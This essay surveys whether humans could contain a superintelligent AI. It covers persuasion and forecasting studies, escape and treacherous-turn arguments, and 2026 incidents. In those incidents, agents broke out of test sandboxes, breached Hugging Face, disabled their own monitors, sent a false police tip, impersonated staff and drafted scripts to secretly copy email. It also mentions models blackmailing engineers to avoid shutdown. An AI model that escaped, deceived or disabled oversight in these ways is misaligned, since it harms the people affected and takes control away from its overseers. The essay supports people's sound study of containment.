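In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly that position matters more than intelligence. They distinguish intelligence from power, which is the ability to change one's surroundings. People today have much the same brains as people in the Stone Age but vastly more power, because they have inherited tools and knowledge. A brilliant newcomer without them might achieve very little. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Kapoor argues that even a capable AI needs human and institutional choices before it can wield power in the real world.

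If this is right, guards should focus mainly on what an AI can reach and how much people let it control, and less on how intelligent it is. The obvious objection is that intelligence helps an AI gain power. A contained AI that could only exchange text with people would have two promising ways to do so. It could foresee events better than its guards, or persuade them to give it more access.

In a passage that a reader quotes on Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI Snake Oil, the two predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events, particularly if the humans worked in teams and had simple automated tools. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They thought chess was unusual in allowing performance so far above the human level, and that in many other tasks people were already close to the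 best performance possible.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a response to the essay, describes the predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already falsified or soon to be. The 2026 evidence against the forecasting prediction is more mixed than this suggests, but the evidence against the persuasion prediction is fairly strong.

### Forecasting

On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, in a seasonal forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants. Other AI systems came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The questions included the price of oil and whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centres. Jeffrey Liang built the winning system in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars.

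The win doesn't quite refute Narayanan and Kapoor, because they were writing about trained people, especially in teams, and the people who enter the Cup are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. Metaculus, the website that runs the Cup, made a more direct comparison from January to April 2026, when ten professional forecasters and the best AI systems answered the same 99 questions. Metaculus combined each side's forecasts into a team forecast. The human team finished ahead by an average of 1.25 points per question, but the difference was not statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.37 points behind to 4.87 ahead. In the second quarter of 2025, the humans had led by about 20 points.

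A separate test, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records of accurate prediction. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that an AI system had ranked above them for the first time on questions taken from prediction platforms, including markets where people bet on future events. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes this. Its *Not So Fast* points out that forecasts from an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown, so some AI systems may mostly be copying the market. *The copier line* adds that the human forecasts date from a single exercise in July 2024. Good Judgment's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* also says that Metaculus's professionals are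 not superforecasters, and that AI companies have not accepted its invitation to a proper contest.

AI has therefore roughly caught up with good human forecasters, but nobody has shown that it is far ahead of them. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* describes two possibilities. Humans may already be near a basic limit on how well anyone can predict world events, in which case AI will level off a little above them. Otherwise, AI will keep improving until it is far ahead. AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* expects AI to become wildly superhuman at most things but not at forecasting, which it compares to Candy Land, a children's board game that depends entirely on luck. If so, we could infer little about an AI's other abilities from its failure to pull ahead on election forecasts.

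To escape, an AI would need to know how a particular guard would react to one message instead of another. This is closer to a conditional forecast, which estimates how one event would change the chances of a second, than to an election forecast. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year ago that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and experts think it is still behind top superforecasters on them. That is mildly reassuring for guards, although AI has just closed a similar gap on ordinary questions in about a year.

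### Persuasion

The best evidence on persuasion comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging text messages for about 14 minutes with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them to support it. They weren't told which they were talking to. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

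| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift they achieved | AI's lead over them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | The tournament itself | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | The topics a week in advance | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
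| Debaters who returned for coaching | Eight more hours, with the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The humans had good reason to try hard, since the best in most groups could win up to £1,000. The debaters also chose the topics. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments did better than the AI's average, once the researchers allowed for chance. Among listeners who initially opposed the policy, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group.

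In the fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was narrower: it concerned persuading people to act against their own self-interest. Changing one's mind about a policy requires no sacrifice, and giving away part of a £1 bonus requires very little. The humans in the experiments also worked alone and without automated tools. The results therefore don't settle the prediction, but they count against the idea behind it, that trained people are already close to the limit of persuasion.

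The most useful result for containment is the one case in which the AI lost its advantage. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. In another version of the experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write short messages at the debaters' speed. Its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, with a confidence interval of −1.7 to 1.6 points. It also made fewer factual claims per conversation, about 12 instead of about 37, and the number of claims predicted persuasiveness across all the groups. Listeners could hardly tell which claims were false.

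Guards could impose the same limit by letting an AI send about 50 words every minute and a half, but it could still send some 16,000 words in an eight-hour day. In the experiment, the limit reduced the number of claims because every conversation ended after at most ten exchanges, so guards would also have to limit the length of conversations. The slower AI was still as persuasive as a coached debater, and nobody knows what a much more intelligent system could do with 50 words.

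When the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Guards might benefit from a long delay between an AI's request for more access and their decision, if the AI couldn't talk to them in the meantime.

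The listeners in these experiments were paid volunteers who had little to lose by changing their minds. A trained guard with orders to refuse might be much harder to persuade. Guards would also know they were talking to an AI, but this may not help much, since earlier research found that labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive.

Narayanan and Kapoor's list of their newsletter's most important essays, *At a glance*, includes no reply to the persuasion study or the Metaculus Cup. But in July, a month after the persuasion study first appeared, Narayanan (2026) said in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the wider theory remains correct unless there is a discontinuity such as AI that improves itself. In an interview with Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, he argued that many bottlenecks separate advances in AI's capabilities from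 their effects on society, and that getting past them will take decades. This may well be true of the economy, where millions of people and organisations have to change how they work. The argument is less reassuring about containment, because a contained AI might need to persuade only a few people in one building.

### Persuading a guard

In 2002, Yudkowsky began using role-plays to try to show that a person could talk a guard into releasing an AI. He played an AI in a sealed computer, and a volunteer who doubted that any AI could persuade them played its gatekeeper. They exchanged text messages for at least two hours. The gatekeeper could refuse for any reason, and Yudkowsky could not offer real money or favours in return for release. He reported that the first two gatekeepers let him out. In three later games with larger sums at stake, he won one and lost two.

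These games are weak evidence. Yudkowsky reported the results himself and never published the conversations, so nobody can check what persuaded the gatekeepers. Three wins in five games are consistent with a true success rate between about 15% and 95%. The gatekeepers risked some money or pride, but they knew no dangerous machine would get out. On the other hand, a superintelligence could be more persuasive than Yudkowsky. The games still show that a confident promise to keep saying no isn't a reliable safeguard.

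Vermeer and Heitzenrater are more hopeful about guards. They hypothesise that an AI relying on persuasion couldn't be sure of success and would risk detection. Someone who refuses to help may also warn everyone else.

An example shows how much that warning could matter. Suppose an AI needs any three of ten officials to approve its release, and has an independent 30% chance of persuading each one. If it can ask all ten, it has about a 62% chance of succeeding. But if every official who refuses also reports the attempt, and the guards then cut the AI off, the first three officials it asks must all say yes, and its chance falls to 2.7%.

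The officials can report an attempt only if they recognise it. Vinge's prisoner hoped to get out by giving "helpful advice", and an AI might similarly write an honest-looking report explaining that it could cure more diseases with a faster network connection. The officials might also not decide independently. If they have the same training and employer, an argument that persuades one of them will probably persuade others, and the chance of three approvals in a row could be much closer to 30% than to 2.7%.

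## Why might a future superintelligence escape every human limit?

Many writers expect a superintelligence to cooperate until it finds a route out that nobody is watching. They think it would be too patient to ask one official after another for its release, which would soon give it away, and that it would need to succeed only once. Bostrom made much of this argument in *Superintelligence*. *The Problem* (2025) is a shorter version from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Yudkowsky and Soares work. Their own book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Aguirre's *Control Inversion* came out the same year.

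Their combined argument has five premises:

1. Almost any goal gives an AI a reason to resist restriction. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence.
2. A far more capable mind finds options that its keepers haven't considered. MIRI relies heavily on this claim, as do Yudkowsky and Soares.
3. Such a mind can behave well until resistance would succeed. Bostrom calls the moment when it stops cooperating the treacherous turn.
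4. One failure may be irreversible, so keepers can't learn by trial and error. This is central to Yudkowsky and Soares's book.
5. Keepers have to open channels to the machine to get any use from it. MIRI says so directly, and Aguirre adds that competition would push them to open more.

The argument also assumes that the AI's goals conflict with people's. MIRI thinks they would by default, because developers train neural networks instead of writing goals into them, and training may produce a goal that only resembles the intended one. People similarly evolved a taste for sugar rather than a wish for good nutrition. Anyone testing containment can grant this assumption, because containment is supposed to work whatever the AI's goals are.

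### Do most goals give a reason to resist?

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, says in One Decision's *The AI threat no one knows how to stop* that an AI with the goal of getting from Britain to North America can derive the sub-goal of getting to an airport. Bostrom observed that some sub-goals are useful for nearly every goal, including staying in operation, keeping the same goal and acquiring resources. An AI can't finish a job after somebody switches it off. MIRI therefore compares people who interfere with an AI to a wall in the way of a machine that is moving a ball up a hill.

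Suppose an AI can let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on, which lets it choose among *k* others. If we pick its goal at random, so that each outcome is equally likely to be its favourite, the chance that it prefers shutdown is 1/(*k* + 1), or one in ten when *k* is nine. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in a wide class of idealised environments, most goals similarly make it best to keep options open. The theorem implies that willingness to shut down is rare among possible goals, but nobody picks an AI's goal at random, so the theorem doesn't establish how hard that willingness is to train.

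Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in a 2019 article for *Scientific American* that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. In their view, animals evolved a survival instinct because it helped them reproduce, and a machine that didn't evolve would have no such instinct unless somebody built it in.

This is a good objection to most films about robots, but it mostly misses Bostrom's argument, which doesn't depend on instincts. An AI that only wanted to fetch coffee would still have a reason to stay switched on until it had fetched it. Hinton also disagrees with LeCun. According to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), he points out that language models have already tried to blackmail engineers to avoid shutdown. The models did this in staged tests, and they may have been imitating the many characters in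 human writing who don't want to die, rather than reasoning that they had to stay on to achieve a goal. The difference wouldn't matter much to the people guarding such a model.

LeCun is more convincing when he says that builders can choose a machine's goals. According to ERR's *TI pioneer*, Stuart Russell favours AI that is never completely certain of its goal. He and several colleagues showed in 2016 why this uncertainty could make an AI leave its off switch alone. Suppose the AI estimates that a plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its users and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Carrying it out is worth 2 on average. If the AI lets its users veto the plan, and they always judge correctly, the bad outcome never happens and the average rises to 6.

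The advantage of allowing a veto shrinks as the AI becomes more certain. At 99% certainty, going ahead is worth 9.8 and allowing a veto is worth 9.9. If the users would misjudge more than one plan in a hundred, the AI would, by its own estimate, serve their interests better by ignoring them. A full superintelligence might often be that confident, and might be right about its users' mistakes. Russell's approach is therefore more reassuring for a system that is only modestly better than people.

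The economist Joshua Gans proposed an unusual objection in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). An AI with the goal of making paperclips might gain from switching on a second AI that specialised in accumulating power. But in Gans's model, the second AI would spend everything on gaining more power and return nothing, so the first would leave it off. The paperclip AI would face the same control problem that people do. The objection works only if gaining power requires a separate agent that the first AI can't control. An AI that learned more or acquired more computers for itself wouldn't have this problem.

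A modest goal may not remove the danger either. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) suggests that an AI could come to seek power for its own sake if power repeatedly helps it earn rewards. Some people seem to do this, but the claim about AI is a conjecture.

### Waiting until resistance would work

An AI with a reason to resist human control may still comply if an escape attempt is too likely to fail. Let *c* be how well the AI can achieve its goal under human control, on a scale where 0 is what it would achieve after a failed escape and 1 is what it would achieve after a successful one. If *p* is the chance that an escape would succeed, trying is worthwhile only when *p* > *c*. If *c* is 0.3, the AI complies when its chance of success is 5% but tries to escape when that chance rises to 60%, even though its goal hasn't changed.

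An AI might behave well while it is weak and turn against its keepers once it is strong enough to succeed. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn, and it means that keepers may learn very little from years of good behaviour. MIRI compares testing an AI to giving a candidate for high office some power in a board game while the candidate knows you are watching. AI systems can already notice some tests. In *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Gibbs (2026) quotes Christiano's view that they adjust their behaviour to what they believe an evaluator is looking for. A treacherous turn would require this ability, among others, but a model can recognise a test without having any plan for afterwards.

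Keepers could prevent the turn by reducing *p* or increasing *c*. For example, they could increase *c* by making the AI depend on a reward, one of the control methods in Bostrom's list, which Alfonseca and colleagues reproduce. *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do* is more optimistic. It uses examples from evolutionary biology and game theory to argue that powerful agents often cooperate or avoid each other, so even a misaligned AI would be quite unlikely to subjugate or eradicate people.

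MIRI's answer to arguments of this kind is that people stopped "trading" with horses after they invented the car, because they had found more efficient ways to do what horses did. Cooperation lasts only while both sides gain more from it than from overpowering the other. As an AI becomes more capable, *p* probably rises, and there is no obvious reason for *c* to rise too. The optimistic essay is about agents that are powerful relative to each other, which describes people and a limited superintelligence better than people and a full one.

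The turn also requires the AI to hide its intentions, which it would have to learn to do. MIRI admits that the first AI systems to plot against their evaluators have been fairly bad at it, but worries that observers will see the incompetence and conclude that the behaviour is harmless. An essay in the online magazine Persuasion adds that users can now read much of a chatbot's reasoning as it works, which programmers could never do so easily with older software.

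Both points suggest that keepers might catch an AI before it became a good liar, but they could also waste the opportunity. MIRI warns that training an AI not to have dangerous thoughts may only teach it to hide them. According to the introduction to Christiano's lectures, published by Christiano and Wiblin, models that developers penalise for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Clumsy deception is a much more useful warning if people investigate its cause than if they train the model until the deception is no longer visible.

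### Options nobody has considered

Conitzer, a computer scientist, points out that nobody can give an example of an option that humans couldn't have imagined. He instead uses an analogy in which ants had somehow been able to align humans with the ants' interests. The ants could have prepared for a larger, stronger ant, but they couldn't have written a rule about pesticide or motorways because they had no concept of either.

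Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a beginner can be sure of losing to Stockfish, one of the best chess engines, without being able to say which moves will beat them. Someone who could predict all of Stockfish's moves would play as well as Stockfish. Similarly, guards who can't think of a way out of their own building have only weak evidence that there isn't one.

MIRI also argues from speed. It says we should expect a superintelligence to be at least like a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times as fast as normal people and never stop working. Each week, they would do about two hundred years of thinking. MIRI concedes that their technology wouldn't advance ten thousand times faster, just as a car a hundred times faster wouldn't make shopping a hundred times quicker. But it expects them to work like the designers of space probes, who plan and simulate a great deal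 because each real test is slow and expensive.

Critics say that this treats intelligence as omnipotence. The Persuasion essay argues that intelligence is a collection of skills rather than a single quantity, and that self-improvement would level off, as nearly all real processes do. In Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the programmer Maciej Cegłowski imagines Stephen Hawking trying to get a cat into its carrier. Hawking understood far more than the cat, but he couldn't force it into the carrier if it didn't want to go.

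The example of Hawking and the cat shows that intelligence is not enough if you can't act. But although a cat may get its way for an afternoon, people still decide where it lives and whether it has kittens. They can do this because they have tools, money and other people to help them, and a superintelligence with internet access might acquire all of these. If it had no access to anything, it would be more like Hawking alone with the cat. Even if improvement levels off, it could do so far above human ability, as it may in chess.

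The omnipotence charge is a fair criticism of how people use this premise. "It might think of something" applies equally to every barrier, so it can't help anyone choose between them. If we assume that the AI always has another option, the sealed vault with two lamps looks as hopeless as the agent on the open internet. But an AI has to carry out any plan through some physical connection to the world, and the vault has far fewer of these. Likewise, a person locked in a concrete cell couldn't have used pesticide on the ants, even though the ants had no concept of it.

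People who expect escape can accept all of this, because an AI doesn't need unlimited power to escape, only enough of an advantage to get past the barrier around it. MIRI's example is a modern army against one from the eleventh century. The modern army obeys the same laws of physics and can lose soldiers, but it would win easily. It is much less clear whether a superintelligence would have that kind of advantage over a well-designed vault, and nobody has a way to measure either the AI's abilities or the vault's security against them.

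### How final would a failure be?

Engineers usually make things safe by letting them fail and fixing them. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this stops working once an AI is capable of taking over. After that point, engineers can no longer test it and repair their mistakes, and none of their earlier tests included an AI with a real opportunity to take over. They compare this to a space probe, which engineers can't bring back for repairs after launch.

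Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, similarly told Reed (2026) that there would be a "phase shift" as models moved beyond human intelligence. He thinks the AI companies' plans to control superintelligence could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that they will.

The AI might also make recovery difficult on purpose. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith contrasts this with a plane crash or a nuclear meltdown, which does terrible damage but involves nothing that deliberately obstructs the cleanup.

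A 2025 RAND study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, gives some grounds for doubt. Vermeer and two colleagues considered whether an AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, a pandemic or deliberate changes to the climate. They couldn't rule it out but found it would be immensely difficult, because people are numerous, adaptable and spread across the planet. The AI would have to intend extinction, control important physical systems, persuade or deceive people without detection, and be able to run without human maintenance. They also expected most extinction threats to develop slowly enough for people to respond.

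The study is a serious challenge to MIRI, whose research leaders put the chance of extinction at over 90% if governments don't intervene aggressively. MIRI would dispute that extinction requires intent, since it thinks a superintelligence could make the Earth uninhabitable as a side effect of building machinery. But neither position settles whether people could contain a superintelligence, because an AI could escape and take control of the world without killing everyone. An AI that still needed people to run its power stations would have good reason to keep them alive. A slow threat would give people more time, but they could respond only if they still had the means.

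A failed escape is a different matter, because keepers can learn from it. Suppose each attempt has a chance *q* of succeeding, and each failure has a chance *d* of making the keepers shut the AI down permanently. If the AI keeps trying, its chance of eventually escaping is

*q* / (*q* + *d*(1 − *q*)).

With *q* at 5%, the AI's overall chance of escaping is 5% if every failure leads to shutdown, about 10% if half of them do, and about 34% if only one in ten does. If the keepers never react, it will certainly escape eventually. MIRI expects a superintelligence to hide its preparations and try several approaches at once, which would make *d* small. Keepers can raise *d* by watching closely and deciding in advance what would make them switch the machine off.

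### Why keepers would open channels

Like Chalmers, MIRI accepts that people could make a superintelligence harmless by cutting it off completely, but that would also make it useless. People build AI to change the world, so they give it the access it needs to do that.

Aguirre's *Control Inversion* explains why the access would tend to grow. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 435*, quotes its central claim, that as AI becomes more autonomous it will "less and less bestow power" and "more and more absorb power". In the paper's analogy, a chief executive experiences time at a fiftieth of the speed of her rapidly growing company, so her staff get through about a year while she works for a week. Almost nothing happens if she insists on approving every decision, so even with an entirely loyal staff, she could end up approving fewer and relying on summaries they write for her.

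Aguirre defines meaningful human control as people's ability to understand a system, change its goals, set boundaries on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. His slow executive clearly would not understand her company. But containment mainly requires boundaries and a reliable way to stop the system, and she could have both without understanding much. She could forbid anyone to send anything out of the building until she had read it. The company would then be contained but extremely slow, and competitors would probably overtake it.

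A country at war might give AI control of strategy if AI became better at it than generals, because keeping people in charge would mean accepting worse strategy. An article in Understanding AI, a newsletter, predicts instead that military AI will make more and more tactical choices, as self-driving cars already do, while generals keep control of strategy. A reader objected that this assumes AI will never be better than the generals at strategy.

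People can also lose control of an AI that never tries to escape. Jones (2026), in a lecture at Gresham College, described operators who become supervisors and then disengaged passengers, less skilled and less willing to question the machine. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) adds that AI agents could become so involved in power grids and financial systems that people would find it hard to deactivate them. Shutting them down could then cause a disaster, even though the off switch might still work.

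Aguirre thinks people might be able to build a controlled superintelligence by using formally verified systems and expanding their abilities gradually and with extreme care, but he says this would require a near-complete reversal of current priorities and practices. He is pessimistic mainly about whether people would build and maintain containment, so even a perfect design wouldn't resolve his concern.

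### Christiano's lectures

Christiano gave the most prominent recent version of the escape argument in the Hinton Lectures in Toronto on 9–11 November 2026. He is on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and used to lead safety work at the US government's main AI agency, but he spoke only for himself. He defines an AI takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and decide what happens on Earth, and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military.

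He expects AI systems to be better than people at hacking, politics, persuasion, using drones and robots, and developing new weapons. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports his view that, judging by progress since 2018, in four years there could be billions of AI systems that think much faster than the best humans and outperform them at everything. He sees the attack on Hugging Face as a limited version of what a takeover attempt would look like.

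Christiano thinks shutting AI down could be hard mainly because people would have to agree to do it. According to Gibbs, he said an AI could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals off against each other. If a government took drastic action against it, an ordinary person might not know whether the AI was causing the trouble or the government or a technology company was abusing AI. BetaKit adds that people would run risks by giving up AI while their rivals kept using it.

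Most of these difficulties apply to an AI that already operates in many places. An AI confined to one sealed building would have few allies to recruit, and its owner could cut the power without having to persuade the public. In the interview with ERR, Russell says that nobody can simply pull the plug on an AI in the physical world. He thinks a real off switch would need a cryptographic shutdown code that the AI could not disable, or remove by copying itself. This is another reason to build the switch before the AI spreads.

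Christiano's estimates depend on how fast companies develop AI and what precautions they take. The table combines figures from the lectures and from an interview in Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026) with September figures reported in Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026).

| Date | Condition | Period | Christiano's estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September | None stated | One year | 4% |
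| September | None stated | Three years | 15% |
| 9 November | Companies build AI in the fastest and easiest way | None stated | "Something like a coin flip" |
| 9 November | Governments respond realistically | None stated | "Exceptionally high", with no number |
| 16 November | None stated | One year | Closer to 10% than to 1% |
| 16 November | Companies take no precautions that slow them much | One year | Significantly more than 10% |

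The September figures are for a catastrophic loss of control, and the others are for a takeover. Christiano said he had no quantitative model and that any number was somebody's subjective opinion. His coin-flip estimate applies only if companies build AI as quickly and easily as they can, and he hopes the real probability is much lower. Even so, his one-year estimate seems to have roughly doubled in two months. In that time AI made great advances in mathematics, and he saw data suggesting that AI progress had sped up. Both are evidence that a superintelligence could arrive soon, but they are weak evidence about whether it could get out of a well-built container.

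Other well-known estimates cover different events. Hinton told Digital Watch's 2025 session that there was a 20% chance of catastrophic harm to humanity within twenty years. Tegmark told CBS News that an unfettered race to build billions of superintelligent robots would make the chance of losing control "way above 50%" over the next few decades. These estimates can't be averaged with Christiano's figures or MIRI's 90%, but all of them are high enough to matter if even roughly right.

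Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, largely agrees with Christiano but thinks many people will doubt his claim that a future AI that took over its own testing system could go on to take over much more. Zvi lists several ways this might not happen. The AI might get its reward and lose interest, it might decide that going further was too risky, or people might notice in time to fix the problem. An AI that wants only a high score on its current test has little reason to take over anything else, unless it expects someone to correct the score later.

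### Which premises weaken for a limited superintelligence?

The premise about unforeseen options weakens most when the limit is on the system's ability. If a system is only slightly better than the best people, or knows nothing outside chemistry, its keepers can imagine most of what it might try. They can also hire people nearly as good as the system to look for weaknesses. Sealing a full superintelligence in a vault reduces the number of ways it can act on its ideas, but doesn't help its keepers foresee those ideas, because its mind is still far beyond theirs.

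A limited system may also have less reason to resist. If its task ends on Friday, a plan that would take ten years to succeed is worth nothing to it, though it would still have some reason to avoid interruption before then. A system with little chance of escaping also has more to gain by complying, as long as its keepers don't make compliance worthless to it.

If an AI's keepers reset it after each job, it can't remember what it was planning, which makes it harder to wait for the right moment to escape. Resetting isn't complete protection, though, because copies that reason the same way about their situation can act alike without a shared memory. A thousand fresh copies may all obey while escape is impossible, then all try to escape on the day somebody leaves a connection open.

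How hard an escape would be to reverse depends on what the AI could do next. A narrow chemistry system that got onto the internet might do a lot of damage, but it would be bad at evading the people hunting for it. An AI limited only by a shortage of computers could lose that limit as soon as it got out and found more. Bostrom's point about indirect reach applies here, because a system good at designing AI could build a more capable successor after escaping.

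A limited system needs open channels as much as a full one does, because neither is useful if nobody can see its answers. Its owners may even give it more access because they think it is safe, and competition would push them to do the same. Christiano described the attitude behind this competition as "if I don't do this, someone else will", and warned that it could lead to a race to the bottom among AI developers.

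## What do the containment failures of 2026 show?

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google got into real organisations' computer systems during tests that should have kept them away from outside systems. Most of these tests measured hacking skill, so the developers asked the agents to break into practice targets. In some tests, the developers also weakened the safeguards that make released products refuse such work. None of the agents was a full superintelligence, but these incidents give some evidence about how well people contain AI in practice.

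### The incidents

The largest case involved Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) said it was testing its agents in a "highly isolated environment", with reduced safeguards against hacking. The agents got out and compromised Hugging Face's main systems between 11 and 13 July while looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Two research nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, estimated that about 700 agents joined the attack, according to AND Magazine's *The Intruder That Answers To No One*. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that OpenAI noticed the breach on 19 July.

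Anthropic's models reached three organisations between April and July, after a contractor misconfigured a test environment (dates from Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?*). Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case by September. According to Hindustan Times, one model downloaded a real business's user data and deleted records, and another uploaded malicious software that real systems installed.

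Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the testing contractor, Irregular, had left internet access on by mistake and told the developers about it in late July. A Meta model also hacked a real outside service. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular has since confirmed that the breaches disclosed by all four developers were part of the same issue.

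*AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. In June, an OpenAI research agent accessed an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. On 20 September, another agent escaped from an OpenAI training sandbox. OpenAI then paused training and testing of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost", according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

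In October, Anthropic confirmed that one of its agents had sent police a false tip about a murder, according to Auton AI News' *Anthropic AI Agent Filed False Murder Tip Autonomously* (2026). Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports that, the same month, agents in an outside evaluation probed the research organisation's website and impersonated its staff, but accessed no private data. OpenAI also disclosed that two of its agents had disabled or weakened tools that monitored them, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*. On 18 November, it disclosed that another agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but had never run them.

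This list is certainly incomplete. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour by their models. Many may be trivial, and most of them probably didn't involve an escape.

### Open doors and defeated barriers

In the Irregular cases, the testers wrongly believed the agents had no route to the internet. OpenAI says that in its tests at Irregular, the models had live internet access although the testers had told them they were in a simulation. In one of the Google cases, the fictional company that Gemini had to attack shared its name with a real one. An agent in that position can do serious harm while following its instructions, and using a connection left open by mistake doesn't take much intelligence.

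The Hugging Face attack and the escape of 20 September are different because the agents defeated barriers that OpenAI had put in their way. Those barriers were sound only in the sense that OpenAI had built them as intended and didn't know about their weaknesses.

Testers can prevent the first kind of failure by checking that the connection is off, and a disconnected cable stays disconnected however intelligent the AI is. After an AI defeats a barrier, engineers can repair the weakness it exploited, but a better attacker may find another. The July attack is therefore more relevant to superintelligence than all the Irregular cases together. However, OpenAI's environment was much less restrictive than a sealed vault with two lamps, because the agents had some network access for their work.

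The two agents that interfered with OpenAI's monitoring didn't have to get past a barrier. They were doing internal coding jobs and misused access that the company had given them, so a stronger barrier around its network wouldn't have prevented the interference.

Gemini stopped when it detected that it had reached real companies, and one of Anthropic's models also backed off. Their good behaviour is encouraging, but it is not evidence of containment.

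### How long did people take to notice?

The delays ranged from hours to months.

| Case | When it happened | Who noticed, and when | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's models in three organisations | April to July | Irregular told the developers in late July | Up to about three months |
| OpenAI agents probing Hugging Face | 13 May | An outside researcher, in September | About four months |
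| Gemini in three companies | May | Irregular told Google in late July | About two to three months |
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | OpenAI, on 19 July | Eight days from the start |
| Escape from OpenAI's training sandbox | 20 September | OpenAI | Days at most |
| First probing of Epoch AI's site | 20 October | Epoch AI, the same day | Hours |

Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher, found evidence that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and used them in May to test the site for weaknesses. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, he thinks OpenAI could have prevented the main attack in July if it had caught this activity at the time. OpenAI says it had already disclosed the May event, but researchers told Reuters that the probing went beyond what the company's August report described. There is no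 evidence that the probing led to a breach.

In July, Hugging Face detected, stopped and announced the attack before OpenAI noticed what its own agents were doing. The attack lasted about two and a half days and OpenAI took eight days to notice, so even if OpenAI had responded the instant it noticed, it would have been too late. An AI that worked ten times faster could finish the same attack in about six hours.

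The table seems to show a large improvement in detection over the year, but some of it may disappear as people discover more incidents. The recent cases listed are only those that people noticed quickly, since an October incident that took four months to discover would still have been unknown at the end of November. Epoch AI, for example, noticed within hours that about 40 agents were probing its site, according to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*, and the company running the evaluation warned it the next morning.

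Outsiders also found several of the incidents. Two people familiar with the RubyGems incident, which involved the software package repository of that name, told Reuters that OpenAI's employees learned their AI was responsible only after an AI safety group found the activity. This is a poor sign for containment, because the people who run an AI have its logs and should be better placed to notice what it does than outsiders, who see only what reaches them.

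### AISI's 122 runs

AISI's figures are unusual because they include the runs in which nothing went wrong. Unauthorised actions occurred in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. If the runs were independent, the true rate under the same conditions is probably between 4% and 15%.

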